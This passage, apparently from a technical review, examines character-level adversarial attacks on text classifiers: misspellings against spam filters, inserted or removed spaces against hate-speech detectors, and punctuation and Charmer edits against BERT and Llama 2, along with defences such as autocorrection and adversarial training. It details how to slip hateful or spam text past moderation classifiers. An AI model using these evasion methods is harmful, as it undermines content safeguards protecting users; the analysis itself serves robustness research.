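The toy classifier's unknown token could be worth −0.2 or −1.0. Real classifiers learn this value from their training data. In the Enron collection, 70% of unknown tokens occurred in spam. Gao and colleagues concluded that their attack could push legitimate mail towards the "spam" label more easily than push spam away from that label.

How strongly an unknown token suggests spam depends on how much of the text was spam. If spam and legitimate mail contained equal numbers of words, the token would be 2.3 times as common in spam. Graham's method of scoring words would then give it a spam probability of 0.7, whereas his own filter gave new words 0.4. In the hate-speech detector that Gröndahl and colleagues inspected, the unknown token counted as evidence of harmless text, which helps anyone who disguises an insult. On the Enron data, however, a spammer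 who misspells a suspicious word replaces it with a token that is also suspicious.

This probably also explains why, in the table, misspelling random words reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 30% on Enron, while the median loss across the eight collections was only 2.6%. Thirty random misspellings can add as many as 30 unknown tokens to a legitimate email, and on Enron those alone may be enough to make it look like spam.

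The fall in accuracy on Enron therefore overstates how useful the attack would be to a spammer, since it includes legitimate messages that the classifier wrongly marked as spam. But the attack must also have made some spam pass as legitimate. If half the test messages were spam, an accuracy of 25.8% means the classifier got at least 48% of the spam wrong, even if it also got every legitimate message wrong. In one published example, the spam score of a loan advertisement fell from 1.00 to 0.14, and the only new misspellings in the quoted part were "nwes" and "thuosands".

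The lean may also explain why results differ between classes. In another test, Gao and colleagues measured the classes separately and found that after-attack accuracy was 20% on negative texts and 60% on positive ones. An average over both classes hides this difference, which matters a lot to an attacker who needs the classifier to make one particular error.

### Letters instead of punctuation

DeepWordBug inserted letters into words and did not test inserted punctuation. A dot or hyphen has the same effect on a word-dictionary model only if cleaning leaves it in the word. Gao and colleagues' cleaning would probably have removed it, since the text the LSTM received in their Enron examples lacks the question marks, full stops and apostrophes of the original emails.

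The examples don't show whether the cleaning deleted these marks, which would undo such an attack, or replaced them with spaces. Splitting a word with a space can also be an attack. *TextBugger* (2018), which describes a similar attack on commercial services, includes it among five possible edits, but only for words of fewer than six letters, because a longer word might split into two real ones. The sender of the loan advertisement had already split "refinance" into "ref inance", which reached the LSTM as "ref" and an unknown token.

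If text cleaning keeps punctuation, inserting a hyphen may be more reliable than inserting a random letter, because a hyphen rarely turns one dictionary word into another. Later researchers built a version of DeepWordBug that inserts apostrophes and hyphens, and used it against BERT.

### Training on misspellings and correcting them

Gao and colleagues tried two defences. The first was adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered texts that keep their correct labels. They generated 20,000 altered texts and trained the model on these and the originals for ten rounds. Accuracy on altered texts rose from around 12% to 62%, while accuracy on normal texts fell slightly.

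This training can teach a word-dictionary model to give less weight to unknown tokens and more to the remaining words, but not to recognize "terribxle", which still arrives as the unknown token. An attacker could respond by ranking the words again on the retrained model. Gao and colleagues did not report testing this.

The second defence used autocorrect, a freely available Python package, to correct the spelling before an LSTM sorted news into four topics. The table shows the LSTM's accuracy in percent; without any attack it was 88.45%.

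| Change to each selected word | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| One letter inserted | 12.28 | 82.07 |
| Two letters swapped | 14.77 | 77.34 |
| One letter substituted | 12.28 | 74.85 |
| One letter deleted | 14.06 | 62.43 |
| Two letters substituted | 11.90 | 54.54 |
| Two letters deleted | 14.25 | 33.67 |

Without correction, all six changes were about equally damaging, as one would expect if they all produced the unknown token. With correction, accuracy ranged from 82% after one insertion to 34% after two deletions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four topics.

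The package's code, which Snyk's *How to use the autocorrect.word.exact function in autocorrect* reproduces, suggests why. If a word is unknown, the package looks for known words one typo away. If it finds none, it looks for common words two typos away. It then picks the most frequent candidate.

An inserted letter leaves all the original letters in place, so the right word is one deletion away and there are usually few alternatives. "Tezam", for example, could be "team" but few other words. Deleting a letter loses information, so "tem" could be "team", "term", "item" or "them", and the package would probably choose "them" because it is the most frequent. Two deletions can be worse. If "terrible" loses an "r" and the "l", it becomes "teribe", which is one typo away from "tribe". Once the package found "tribe", it would never consider "terrible". Textbook correctors face the same ambiguity.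 *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* lists "giraffe", "graf", "gaffe", "grail" and "craft" as possible corrections of "graffe". The surrounding words would often show which word was meant, and later defences used word recognisers trained to take them into account.

By the same reasoning, a single inserted hyphen should be among the easiest changes to undo, if the corrector treats the hyphen as part of the word. Inserting hyphens between all the letters of "terrible" would leave it seven edits from the original, far more than the package can correct.

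Gao and colleagues also had reservations about correction because the package couldn't process texts in batches, which slowed the classifier considerably. They warned that attackers could hide malicious content in a deliberate misspelling, which the corrector would turn into something ordinary before the classifier received it.

More recent results with the same package look better, but they come from an easier test. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) combined autocorrect with a program that splits run-together words. They trained several classifiers on text processed by both programs, then ran TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug on 498 phishing emails. Against one of the classifiers, a logistic regression model, the attack succeeded on 431 of the 443 emails it attempted. After correction, the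 model detected 406 of those 431 (94%). A similar model trained and tested without the two programs detected 67 of the 423 emails that had evaded it (16%) after basic cleaning.

The benefit of correction varied between classifiers. For one that labels each email according to its nearest neighbours in the training data, correction raised the share of recovered emails, out of those that had fooled it, from 17% to 47%. For a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary, correction lowered the share from 85% to 78%.

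Kulal and colleagues corrected the emails only after the attack had finished, so the attacking program never received a score for corrected text. An attacker who could query the whole system could see which misspellings the corrector repaired and keep the ones it got wrong, such as double deletions.

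## Word and character features compared on seven hate-speech detectors, 2018

Gao and colleagues misspelled words to attack their LSTM but overwrote characters with spaces to attack their CNN, so their results don't show how the same alteration affects word models and character models. Gröndahl and colleagues, at Aalto University in Finland and the University of Padua, made that comparison later in 2018 on hate-speech detectors. They rebuilt seven detectors from four earlier papers. Two of the detectors use sequences of characters and five use words. They then altered only the hateful texts in each test set and measured how much hate speech each detector still caught.

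### The detectors and their training data

Both character models were trained on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, of which 13,590 were personal attacks. According to *Hate Speech Detection* (Pajola, 2018), a master's thesis on the same experiments, each model represents a comment by the 10,000 most common sequences of one to five characters, including spaces, and gives more weight to sequences that occur in fewer comments. One model uses logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from each sequence much as the toy classifier of film reviews adds up words. The other feeds the same weighted sequences into a small neural network. The two models gave the same label to 98.85% of the test comments, so testing both adds little to testing one.

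The five word models learned from tweets. One is a logistic regression model trained on 24,783 tweets labeled as hate speech (1,430), offensive but not hateful (19,190) or neither (4,163). Another is an LSTM trained on 15,809 tweets, about a third of them racist or sexist. The other three each combine a convolutional network with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to an LSTM but simpler. Gröndahl and colleagues trained one CNN+GRU on the first set of tweets, after merging the two labels other than hate speech, another on the second set, and the last on 2,435 tweets about refugees and Muslims, 414 of them hateful.

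### Measuring missed hate speech

Accuracy is a poor measure when hateful texts are rare. Pajola calculated that a detector that called every tweet harmless would be right 94.2% of the time on the three-label tweets with merged labels. Gröndahl and colleagues instead reported the F1 score on the hateful class. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful texts that the detector flags:

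F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of hateful texts the detector flags, FP the number of harmless texts it flags, and FN the number of hateful texts it misses. The score ranges from 0 for a detector that catches no hate speech to 1 for a perfect one.

Because the harmless texts stayed the same, an attack could not change FP or the total number of hateful texts. TP is therefore proportional to F1 / (2 − F1), so the F1 scores before and after an attack show what share of its true positives a detector kept. For example, a detector whose F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.08 kept about 8% of them, since (0.08/1.92) / (0.69/1.31) ≈ 0.08.

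### Why spaces survive cleaning

All seven detectors removed punctuation before classifying a text, according to Gröndahl and colleagues. In *Identifying Hate Speech in Social Media*, Schofield and Davidson use cleaning code adapted from the original three-label detector. The code replaces every run of characters other than letters with one space, so "ter-rible" and "ter.rible" both become "ter rible". Against a detector with this code, inserting punctuation has the same effect as inserting a space. The code also deletes an @ sign and the letters after it, because they normally form a username, which would cut "ter@rible" down to "ter".

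Zhang, Robinson and Tepper (2018) cleaned text differently for the original CNN+GRU. Their paper, *Detecting Hate Speech on Twitter Using a Convolution-GRU Based Deep Neural Network*, lists eight marks that they removed, including commas and exclamation marks but not hyphens or full stops. An inserted hyphen would therefore have stayed in the word.

An added space gets through either kind of cleaning because a word model uses spaces to separate words, and the software can't distinguish an added space from a real one. Gröndahl and colleagues wrote one program that inserted a space at a random position in each content word (roughly, any word other than "the", "of" and the like) and another that deleted every space in the text. Aalto University's blog post about the research, *How to evade hate speech filters with "love"* (2019), gives the examples of "I hate you" becoming "I ha te you" or "Ihateyou".

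The table gives the F1 scores on the hateful class, with the share of the original catch that each detector kept.

| Detector and training data | Before | Spaces inserted | Catch kept | All spaces removed | Catch kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% | 0.54 | 62% |
| Character neural network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% | 0.56 | 65% |
| Word CNN+GRU, three-label tweets (merged) | 0.43 | 0.04 | 7% | 0.00 | under 1% |
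| Word CNN+GRU, racism and sexism | 0.76 | 0.43 | 45% | 0.00 | under 1% |
| Word CNN+GRU, refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.08 | 8% | 0.00 | under 1% |
| Word LSTM, racism and sexism | 0.70 | 0.42 | 49% | 0.00 | under 1% |
| Word logistic regression, three-label tweets | 0.50 | 0.18 | 30% | 0.01 | 2% |

Inserting spaces did not lower the character models' scores because most of the sequences they count were still there. "Terrible" contains 30 sequences of one to five letters, and 21 of them remain in "ter rible". Only 15 remain when two letters are swapped to make "terirble". Accordingly, when Gröndahl and colleagues swapped letters inside words, the character models' scores fell to 0.60 and 0.55.

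Removing all the spaces hurt the character models much more than inserting spaces did, even though it leaves every character sequence inside a word intact. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that the models relied on sequences that mark where words begin and end. In one of Pajola's examples, which supports this, the logistic regression model gave "You are a child" a 0.92 probability of being toxic, apparently because it had learned to associate the sequence "you a", including the space, with insults.

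Gröndahl and colleagues acknowledge that text without spaces is also harder for people to read, but argue that a reader can recover the message. The Aalto University post suggests capitalising the first letter of each word to help. The capitals would not weaken the attack against these seven detectors, which all converted text to lower case.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using characters, because both character models were trained on Wikipedia comments and all the word models on tweets. The comments were longer, with a median of 42 words against 18 to 21 for the tweets. Gröndahl and colleagues had also trained the CNN+GRU and the LSTM on the Wikipedia comments, and these versions did about as well as the character models on unaltered text. Attacking them would have been a fairer test, but the researchers attacked only the seven original pairings of model and dataset.

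Training data clearly affected the results for inserted spaces. The CNN+GRU kept 45% of its detections when trained on the racism and sexism tweets but only 8% when trained on those about refugees and Muslims. The network seems to have mattered less, since the LSTM kept 49% on the racism and sexism tweets. With swapped letters, the CNN+GRU trained on those tweets scored 0.27 and the LSTM 0.40, although Gröndahl and colleagues write that the CNN+GRU withstood every attack better. Training data is less likely to explain the collapse after spaces were removed, because such text gives a word model almost nothing it can use, whatever it was trained on.

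The programs also chose their alterations without querying the detectors, so the scores measure performance against an attacker who applies one rule to everything. Later experiments with attackers who searched for the most damaging edit suggested the opposite about how word and character models compare.

### What the models had learned about unknown words

When the spaces are removed from a comment, a neural word model processes it as one unknown token, so every such comment gets the same label. All four neural word models labeled these comments "harmless". If one had learned to associate the unknown token with hate speech, the attack would have made the detector flag every hateful text.

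The word-based logistic regression model has no unknown token and ignores words that are not on its list. A text without spaces therefore leaves it no word weights to add up, and it assigns whichever of the three labels is its default. Single-word tweets, which have no spaces to remove, may explain why it scores 0.01 instead of zero.

Gröndahl and colleagues also removed the spaces and appended the word "love", as they had in their retest of Perspective, to avoid depending on how a model treats the unknown token. The word models then scored 0.01 or below, and the character models scored 0.52 and 0.55.

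The same tendency to treat unknown words as harmless had made one detector look better than it was. Gröndahl and colleagues tested five of the detectors on tweets that people had labelled offensive but not hateful, to see how many they would wrongly flag as hate speech. The CNN+GRU trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims correctly classified 89% as not hateful, while the other four did so for between 23% and 40%. But on average, over 40% of the words in each tweet were unknown to the CNN+GRU, which is largely why it flagged so few.

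This detector had an unusually small vocabulary. Pajola counted 9,687 distinct tokens in its data, compared with 215,818 in the Wikipedia comments, and Zhang and colleagues' method discards any token that occurs in fewer than five tweets. The hateful examples also covered a narrow range of topics. Only about 1% of the tweets from two broader searches were hateful, so Zhang and colleagues found most of their hateful examples by searching for hashtags such as #banislam. An unfamiliar word was probably a sign that a tweet was about something else. That would also explain why the detector missed 92% of the hateful tweets it had previously caught when inserted spaces turned familiar words into unfamiliar ones.

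### Learning the fragments or ignoring the spaces

For adversarial training, Gröndahl and colleagues doubled each training set by adding a copy of every text with spaces inserted at random. The word models recovered to within 6 to 10 points of their original scores (a point is 0.01 of F1), and the detector trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims rose from 0.08 to 0.63. The researchers had expected limited benefits, because a word of n letters can be split in n − 1 places and the combinations multiply across a sentence. The training probably worked better than expected because a model only has to learn the fragments, not every combination of them. "Terrible" can be split in seven places, which gives 14 fragments, and a common insult would appear in the training data often enough to produce most of its fragments. The character models, which the attack hadn't harmed, scored slightly lower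 after this training, at 0.71.

Adversarial training barely helped the word models when spaces were removed. Their scores stayed at 0.02 or below because each text added to the training data became one long "word", which could help only if exactly the same text appeared again. The character models recovered completely, to 0.75 and 0.76.

Character models also have a simpler defence, which is to delete all spaces in both training and testing. A text then becomes the same string wherever an attacker has added or removed spaces. Deleting spaces lowered the two models' scores from 0.75 to 0.74 and 0.72. It should also work against inserted punctuation if the cleaning first deletes the marks or turns them into spaces.

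Gröndahl and colleagues write that word models have no comparable defence, but software can often work out where the missing spaces belong. Zhang and colleagues already did this for hashtags, using a dictionary to turn "#refugeesnotwelcome" into "refugees not welcome". Restoring spaces is less dependable than deleting them, because some strings can be divided in more than one way and disguised words may not be in the dictionary.

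### The same alterations on subword models

Subword models can recover some information from words that have run together. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of short test sentences for hate-speech detectors, includes hateful sentences with a missing space, such as "Deathto all" followed by the name of a group. WordPiece would probably split "deathto" into "death" and "##to", which preserves the important word. Spaces between letters, as in "k i l l", leave no piece containing the whole word. The table shows the percentage of hateful sentences that each of three detectors flagged.

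| Detector | Ordinary spelling | Missing space | Spaces between letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the three-label tweets | 88.6 | 68.1 | 43.9 |
| BERT, trained on another Twitter collection | 90.7 | 51.1 | 37.6 |
| Perspective | 98.6 | 80.1 | 74.0 |

The sentences differ between columns, so the gaps only roughly show the effect of the spacing. The alterations were also milder than those of Gröndahl and colleagues, since they usually left the rest of the sentence intact.

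Wunderlin applied the original programs to whole texts in German and tested them on HateMonitors, a detector that combines byte-pair encoding with BERT. Because HateMonitors hardly ever used its "hate" label, Wunderlin counted its "offensive" label as hate speech. Of 213 hateful texts, the detector caught about 83 before the attack, about 20 with spaces inserted at random, and 2 with all spaces removed. Unlike the word models, HateMonitors could still split the run-together text into known pieces, but those pieces evidently gave its classifier little sign of hate speech.

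## Apostrophes and hyphens against BERT, 2021 to 2023

Inserting a hyphen into a word splits the word into pieces and also gives BERT the hyphen's embedding, because the hyphen has its own entry in BERT's vocabulary. In *Special Symbol Attacks On NLP Systems*, Formento, Ng and Foo (2021) found that attackers can exploit these embeddings by adding symbols that mean nothing to a reader but push trained classifiers towards a particular label. Adding the symbols to TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, improved all its main measures on three sentiment tasks and on fake news detection.

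A symbol can acquire such a meaning because a classifier learns from anything that coincides with a label. Suppose the toy classifier that adds up the values of the words in a film review has learned a value of +0.3 for a bracket, because a few favourable reviews in its training data contained brackets. Adding nine brackets would then raise the hostile review's total from −2.4 to +0.3 without changing the word "terrible".

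Formento, Ng and Foo also proposed a form of adversarial training aimed at such symbols. *Punctuation-level Attack*, by Wang, Du and colleagues, later limited the attacker to inserting, moving, deleting or replacing a single punctuation mark, which was still enough to fool models of the time on several tasks.

### Random symbols inside words

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, had already tested inserting symbols into words at random. The "intrude" attack in their benchmark, Zéroe, inserts punctuation marks, other keyboard symbols or spaces, as in "h}ar}m}less". The attack never queries the model. A single parameter, p, sets both the share of words altered and the chance of an insertion between any two adjacent letters in those words. Roughly p² of all gaps between letters therefore receive a symbol, which is 4% when p is 0.2 and 64% when p is 0.8.

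Eger and Benz tried this on RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer and on more text. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 76.0% when p was 0.2, to 52.3% at 0.5 and to 34.7% at 0.8, about the same as guessing. They also measured how reliably the model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That score fell from 0.93 to 0.91, 0.85 and 0.66 at the same values of p. The lightest attack did little harm on this task, perhaps because an attacker who picks words at random usually misses the insult.

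Eger and Benz blamed the losses partly on words outside RoBERTa's vocabulary and partly on length, since broken words take up more tokens and the model cuts off text beyond its limit. But RoBERTa uses byte-level byte-pair encoding, which splits an unfamiliar word into fragments instead of replacing it with an unknown token. Length is also an unlikely cause in the sentence-pair task, because the pairs average about 21 words and should stay well below RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens even with a symbol between most letters. The fragments are therefore the most likely explanation.

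### A search that inserts only punctuation

Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023), in *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, adapted DeepWordBug to insert only punctuation. To choose where the marks go, the adapted program deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the classifier's score falls. The original DeepWordBug replaced each word with the unknown token instead of deleting it. The adapted program then works down the ranking, skips very common words, and adds at most one mark to each of the others.

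In "the film was terrible", the program would skip "the" and "was". If "terrible" ranked first, the program would try an apostrophe in each of the seven gaps between its letters and keep the version that lowered the score most. If the label hadn't changed, it would move on to the three gaps in "film". A faster version tries only one random gap per word. In both versions, a separate model rates how similar the altered text is in meaning to the original, with 1 meaning identical, and the program rejects any change that brings the similarity below 0.8.

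Formento and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees no scores and follows the "intrude" rule but uses the same mark throughout. The table shows BERT's accuracy on film reviews after the attack, in percent. Without an attack, its accuracy was 83.8%.

| Inserted mark | Scores visible, every gap tried | Scores visible, one random gap | No scores, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 18.4 | 36.2 | 50.0 |
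| Comma | 18.4 | 35.8 | 58.0 |
| Apostrophe | 19.6 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
| Hyphen | 33.4 | 47.2 | 75.0 |

The apostrophe attack that tried every gap between letters altered about 18% of the words, or three in a review of average length. It needed 47 queries per review, while the version that used a random gap needed 29. In one example, changing "without" to "withou't" alone made the classifier label a hostile review as favourable.

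Hyphens did the least damage in every column. For the attacker without scores, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered accuracy only from 75.2% to 75.0%. BERT's training text contains many hyphenated compounds, so the model may have learned to combine the pieces on either side of a hyphen. Apostrophes are also common, but in English they usually come before a few short endings such as "s" and "t".

### Punctuation compared with letters and synonyms

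Formento and colleagues concluded that punctuation misleads classifiers better than letters do, but their results for BERT on all five datasets support a narrower claim. In MNLI and SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another; in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question; and in QQP, whether two questions mean the same thing. The letters column gives the results of the ordinary DeepWordBug, while the punctuation attacks tried every gap between letters.

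| Dataset | No attack | Letters | Hyphens | Apostrophes | Commas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.8 | 43.2 | 33.4 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| MNLI | 82.8 | 15.6 | 18.4 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| SNLI | 91.2 | 13.4 | 18.8 | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 30.8 | 38.0 | 27.6 | 25.0 |
| QQP | 90.4 | 46.8 | 50.6 | 47.0 | 48.6 |

Hyphens did more damage than letters only on film reviews. Apostrophes did more damage than letters on four datasets, but by a wide margin only on film reviews. DeepWordBug also tried only four versions of each word, while the punctuation program could try every gap between letters. When the punctuation program had to use a random gap, apostrophes did less damage than letters on every dataset except film reviews.

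Formento and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which each attack inserted one particular letter or mark, made the same number of queries and altered the same number of words. On film reviews, apostrophes lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.2 to 5.2 points more than letters did, depending on the letter, and full stops by 4.2 to 8.2 points more. Hyphens ranged from lowering it by 0.8 points less than letters did to 3.2 points more. On QQP, most letters lowered accuracy slightly more than any of the marks did.

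Punctuation lowered BERT's accuracy less than synonyms did on film reviews, but more on MNLI. On film reviews, inserting apostrophes and hyphens lowered accuracy to 17.4% with 75 queries per text, while TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, lowered it to 9.4% with 119. On MNLI, punctuation lowered accuracy to 9.6% and TextFooler to 12.2%. An attack that could use both punctuation and synonyms lowered it to 7.6% on film reviews and 4.2% on MNLI.

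### Fragments, not unknown tokens

The apostrophe's position strongly affected BERT's accuracy, which fell from 39.0% when the attack used one random gap between letters to 19.6% when it tried every gap. This suggests that punctuation did not mislead BERT mainly by creating unknown tokens, as misspellings did with Gao and colleagues' LSTM, since position would then hardly matter.

By contrast, the choice of gap made almost no difference to the two older models in the study, an LSTM and a CNN, as expected of models that use a word dictionary. With apostrophes, the LSTM's accuracy was 19.2% whether the program tried every gap or a random one, and the CNN's was 14.8% both times. With hyphens, the two results for each model differed by no more than 0.2 points. The attacker without scores got a similar result on the LSTM. When p was 0.8, apostrophes, commas, full stops, mixed symbols and random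 letters all left it with the same accuracy. Hyphens left its accuracy 18 points higher, which suggests that the software handled them separately, perhaps by splitting words at the hyphen and recognising some of the parts.

The position of an inserted apostrophe can greatly change its effect on BERT. In "withou't", the WordPiece tokenizer splits the word at the apostrophe, then looks for the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of "withou". That entry is probably "with", so the model receives the opposite of the original word. An apostrophe after "wi" would also break up "without", but it wouldn't produce "with".

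*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It introduces Charmer, an attack designed to succeed with as few edits as possible. Charmer tries a space in place of each character and in each gap between characters, then keeps the 20 positions where the space does the most damage. At each of these positions, it tries deleting the character or putting in each character that occurs in the dataset. It keeps the most damaging result and repeats the process. The attacker needs the model's scores and may make at most ten edits, or 20 in longer news items.

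Charmer changed BERT's label for 97% to 100% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly, with an average of 1.1 to 3.7 edits depending on the dataset. Nothing in the program favours punctuation, but its most common edits on all five datasets inserted marks such as brackets, full stops, commas and question marks. Size and general training evidently did not remove the weakness, since Charmer also succeeded on 94% to 97% of texts against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using a faster search that tests only one place at a time.

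Abad Rocamora and colleagues counted how often each attack on BERT produced an unknown token. The table gives the percentage of attacked sentences that contained at least one.

| Dataset | Charmer | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 0 | 0 | 29.0 |
| QNLI | 10.8 | 0 | 49.9 |
| MNLI | 0 | 0 | 31.7 |
| RTE | 0 | 0 | 16.8 |
| AG's News | 0 | 0 | 47.6 |

QNLI is the exception because its text contains 233 different characters, compared with 55 to 82 in the other datasets. They include Chinese characters and the sign for the Mongolian tugrik, which BERT maps to the unknown token. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues stopped Charmer from using these characters, its success rate on QNLI stayed at 97.68% and the average number of edits rose from 1.94 to 1.95. Unknown tokens didn't give TextBugger an advantage either, as its success rate was lower than Charmer's on all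 five datasets.

### What each defence costs

The obvious defence is to delete the marks before BERT receives the text. Formento and colleagues measured how much accuracy BERT loses on film reviews with this defence and several alternatives. Each cell in the table gives BERT's accuracy in percent without the defence and then with it. The starting figures vary because some defences involve further training. "Blocked" means the defence deletes the inserted mark.

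| Defence | Ordinary reviews | Apostrophe attack | Hyphen attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all punctuation | 83.8, 81.2 | 19.6, blocked | 33.4, blocked |
| Delete all punctuation and retrain | 85.3, 84.7 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delete punctuation inside words | 83.8, 82.6 | 19.6, blocked | 33.4, blocked |
| The same, but keep apostrophes and hyphens | 83.8, 83.8 | 19.6, 19.6 | 33.4, 33.4 |
| Grammar checker | Not measured | 19.6, 65.6 | 33.4, 66.8 |
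| Adversarial training with apostrophes | 84.2, 84.0 | 17.0, 23.4 | Not reported |
| Adversarial training with hyphens | 84.2, 84.4 | Not reported | 29.4, 36.8 |

Deleting all punctuation lowered BERT's accuracy by 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 test reviews. Retraining BERT on text without punctuation reduced the loss to 0.6 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The loss depends on the task. Without retraining, BERT lost 0.4 points on SNLI and 4.0 on QNLI, and even a retrained model lost 1.4 on MNLI.

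Deleting punctuation protects a model only if the attacker inserts nothing else, though Formento and colleagues call a model protected in this way secure. If an attacker writes "ter- rible", with a space after the hyphen, deleting the hyphen leaves "ter rible". The HateCheck and HateMonitors results showed that added spaces can badly hurt detectors based on BERT.

Deleting only the marks inside words preserves normal commas and full stops, and it lowered the score by 1.2 points, or six reviews. The added space defeats this rule. In "ter- rible" the hyphen is at the end of a word, so the software doesn't delete it, and the attack works as if there were no defence. Formento and colleagues point out this weakness and add that the software can't distinguish an attacker's mark from a typing mistake.

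Deleting punctuation inside words, except apostrophes and hyphens, did no harm on film reviews because there was almost nothing to delete. Formento and colleagues counted 922 apostrophes and 718 hyphens inside words in the reviews, but the rest of the five most common marks appeared only 23 times in total. This filter stops an attacker from using full stops or commas inside words, but still allows the apostrophe, which is nearly as damaging. A defender can't separate harmless marks from harmful ones by type, since "don't" and the altered word "withou't" both have an apostrophe before the "t".

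A grammar checker can use more information than the type of mark. Formento and colleagues used LanguageTool, a free checker, to reject texts that fell below a set standard. On film reviews, this raised accuracy under the comma attack from 18.4% to 80.0%, close to the 83.8% without an attack. Under the apostrophe attack, accuracy rose only to 65.6%. With the checker, accuracy under ordinary DeepWordBug was 77.8%, so the checker was better at catching altered letters than apostrophes. It helped less on MNLI, where accuracy with the checker was 42.6% under the apostrophe attack and 46.0% under the hyphen attack.

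These figures don't account for honest writers whose text the checker would reject, because Formento and colleagues did not measure how many ordinary texts it would turn away. Many people make grammatical mistakes when they post comments, and refusing their text would hurt a site far more than losing a point or two of accuracy.

### Why adversarial training gave such different results

Formento and colleagues tried adversarial training, adding enough successful attacks to enlarge the film review data by 20% and training BERT on the result for four rounds. Accuracy under attack rose by 6.4 points for apostrophes and 7.4 points for hyphens, while accuracy on ordinary reviews barely changed. The model still misclassified more than 60% of the reviews under the hyphen attack and more than 75% under the apostrophe attack.

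Eger and Benz got a much larger improvement from the same idea. Training RoBERTa on text altered by "intrude" raised its accuracy on sentence pairs from 34.7% to 80.8% when p was 0.8, and lowered its accuracy on unaltered pairs by about two points. A model trained on the benchmark's nine other kinds of alteration, but not on "intrude", still reached 61.1%.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the attacks work. "Intrude" inserts symbols at random, so a model trained on typical examples will usually handle new ones. Formento and colleagues' search looks for any insertion that still fools the model. If training teaches the model to handle symbols in six of the seven gaps between the letters of "terrible", the search can still use the seventh.

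Charmer is an intermediate case because it searches for the worst edit but can be limited to one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on the edits Charmer made to film reviews. The success rate of a single edit fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, while accuracy on unedited text fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. The training did not protect against TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms and succeeded about 95% of the time both before and after. Adversarial training can evidently protect against one well-chosen mark, with some loss of accuracy, but an attacker who can add a mark to every important word has many more chances to mislead the classifier.

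### Can people still read it?

An attack on a moderation system is useful only if readers still understand the message. Formento and colleagues report that texts with added apostrophes and hyphens kept their meaning perfectly and were far quicker to read than texts with added letters. They base this on tests with two people each and an automatic similarity score.

Two students compared 100 altered film reviews with the originals and judged every pair similar. They correctly identified whether a review was favourable or hostile 98% of the time and agreed closely with each other. This is good evidence that one mark in a few words doesn't hide the meaning, but two readers can't represent everyone, including people with dyslexia or limited English.

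The students' ratings of grammar are much less useful. On a scale where 5 means no mistakes, the published averages are 3.14 for the originals and 4.43 for the altered reviews. These were probably swapped, since inserting stray apostrophes should not improve grammar. On the altered reviews, the students agreed with one another no more than they would have by chance.

Two other people took a reading-speed test adapted from one that clinicians use to diagnose reading difficulties, in which they read lists of 36 separate words aloud. They read 87 words a minute with ordinary spelling, 63 with apostrophes, 33 with mixed symbols and 7 with random letters. Apostrophes slowed them by about 27%. Without context, the words were probably harder to recognise than they would be in a sentence.

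The claim that apostrophes make reading 800% faster comes from the gap between 63 and 7. But that gap was measured at the heaviest setting, p = 0.8, which turned "financially" into "fdiunlavnyckiwaulvlwyv". DeepWordBug makes far lighter changes, such as "terribxle", so the test gives little evidence on whether "terrib'le" is easier to read than "terribxle".

The automatic score has a different problem, as it seems to have been computed without the marks. Formento and colleagues measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that software can compare texts. On film reviews, apostrophes, hyphens and commas scored exactly 1.0 even when p was 0.8 and most gaps in most words contained a mark, while random letters scored 0.62. If the encoder had received the marks and still recognised the words, its scores would probably have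 been close to 1 but varied.

The deletion doesn't seem to happen before the text reaches the encoder. For this check, TextAttack, the library Formento and colleagues used, provides code that passes sentences to the encoder without removing anything. But the encoder has its own text-cleaning step, which the programmer Krupal Modi found while inspecting the large version. In a forum thread started by Modi (2019), *What exactly is considered as OOV for the Universal Sentence Encoder*, Daniel Cer, one of the encoder's developers, explained that the model has about 200,000 listed words and assigns every other word to one of 400,000 additional embeddings. If "ter'rible" reached that stage with its apostrophe, it would almost certainly get a different embedding from "terrible", and the score would change.

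The most likely explanation is therefore that the encoder's cleaning step deletes these marks and rejoins the letters. This is an inference, because Modi asked about the large version and TextAttack uses the standard one by default. Full stops are harder to explain because they lowered the score to 0.91 on film reviews when p was 0.8, but scored 1 like the other marks in the attacks on the sentence-pair datasets.

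If the encoder does delete the marks, its perfect scores show only that the original letters remain in order. The deletion would also affect the comparison with DeepWordBug, because both programs had to keep similarity above 0.8, a limit that could rule out damaging changes to letters but never an added apostrophe or hyphen. Some of punctuation's advantage over letters may therefore come from the encoder rather than from a particular weakness in BERT.

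## Invisible characters and the limits of Unicode normalisation

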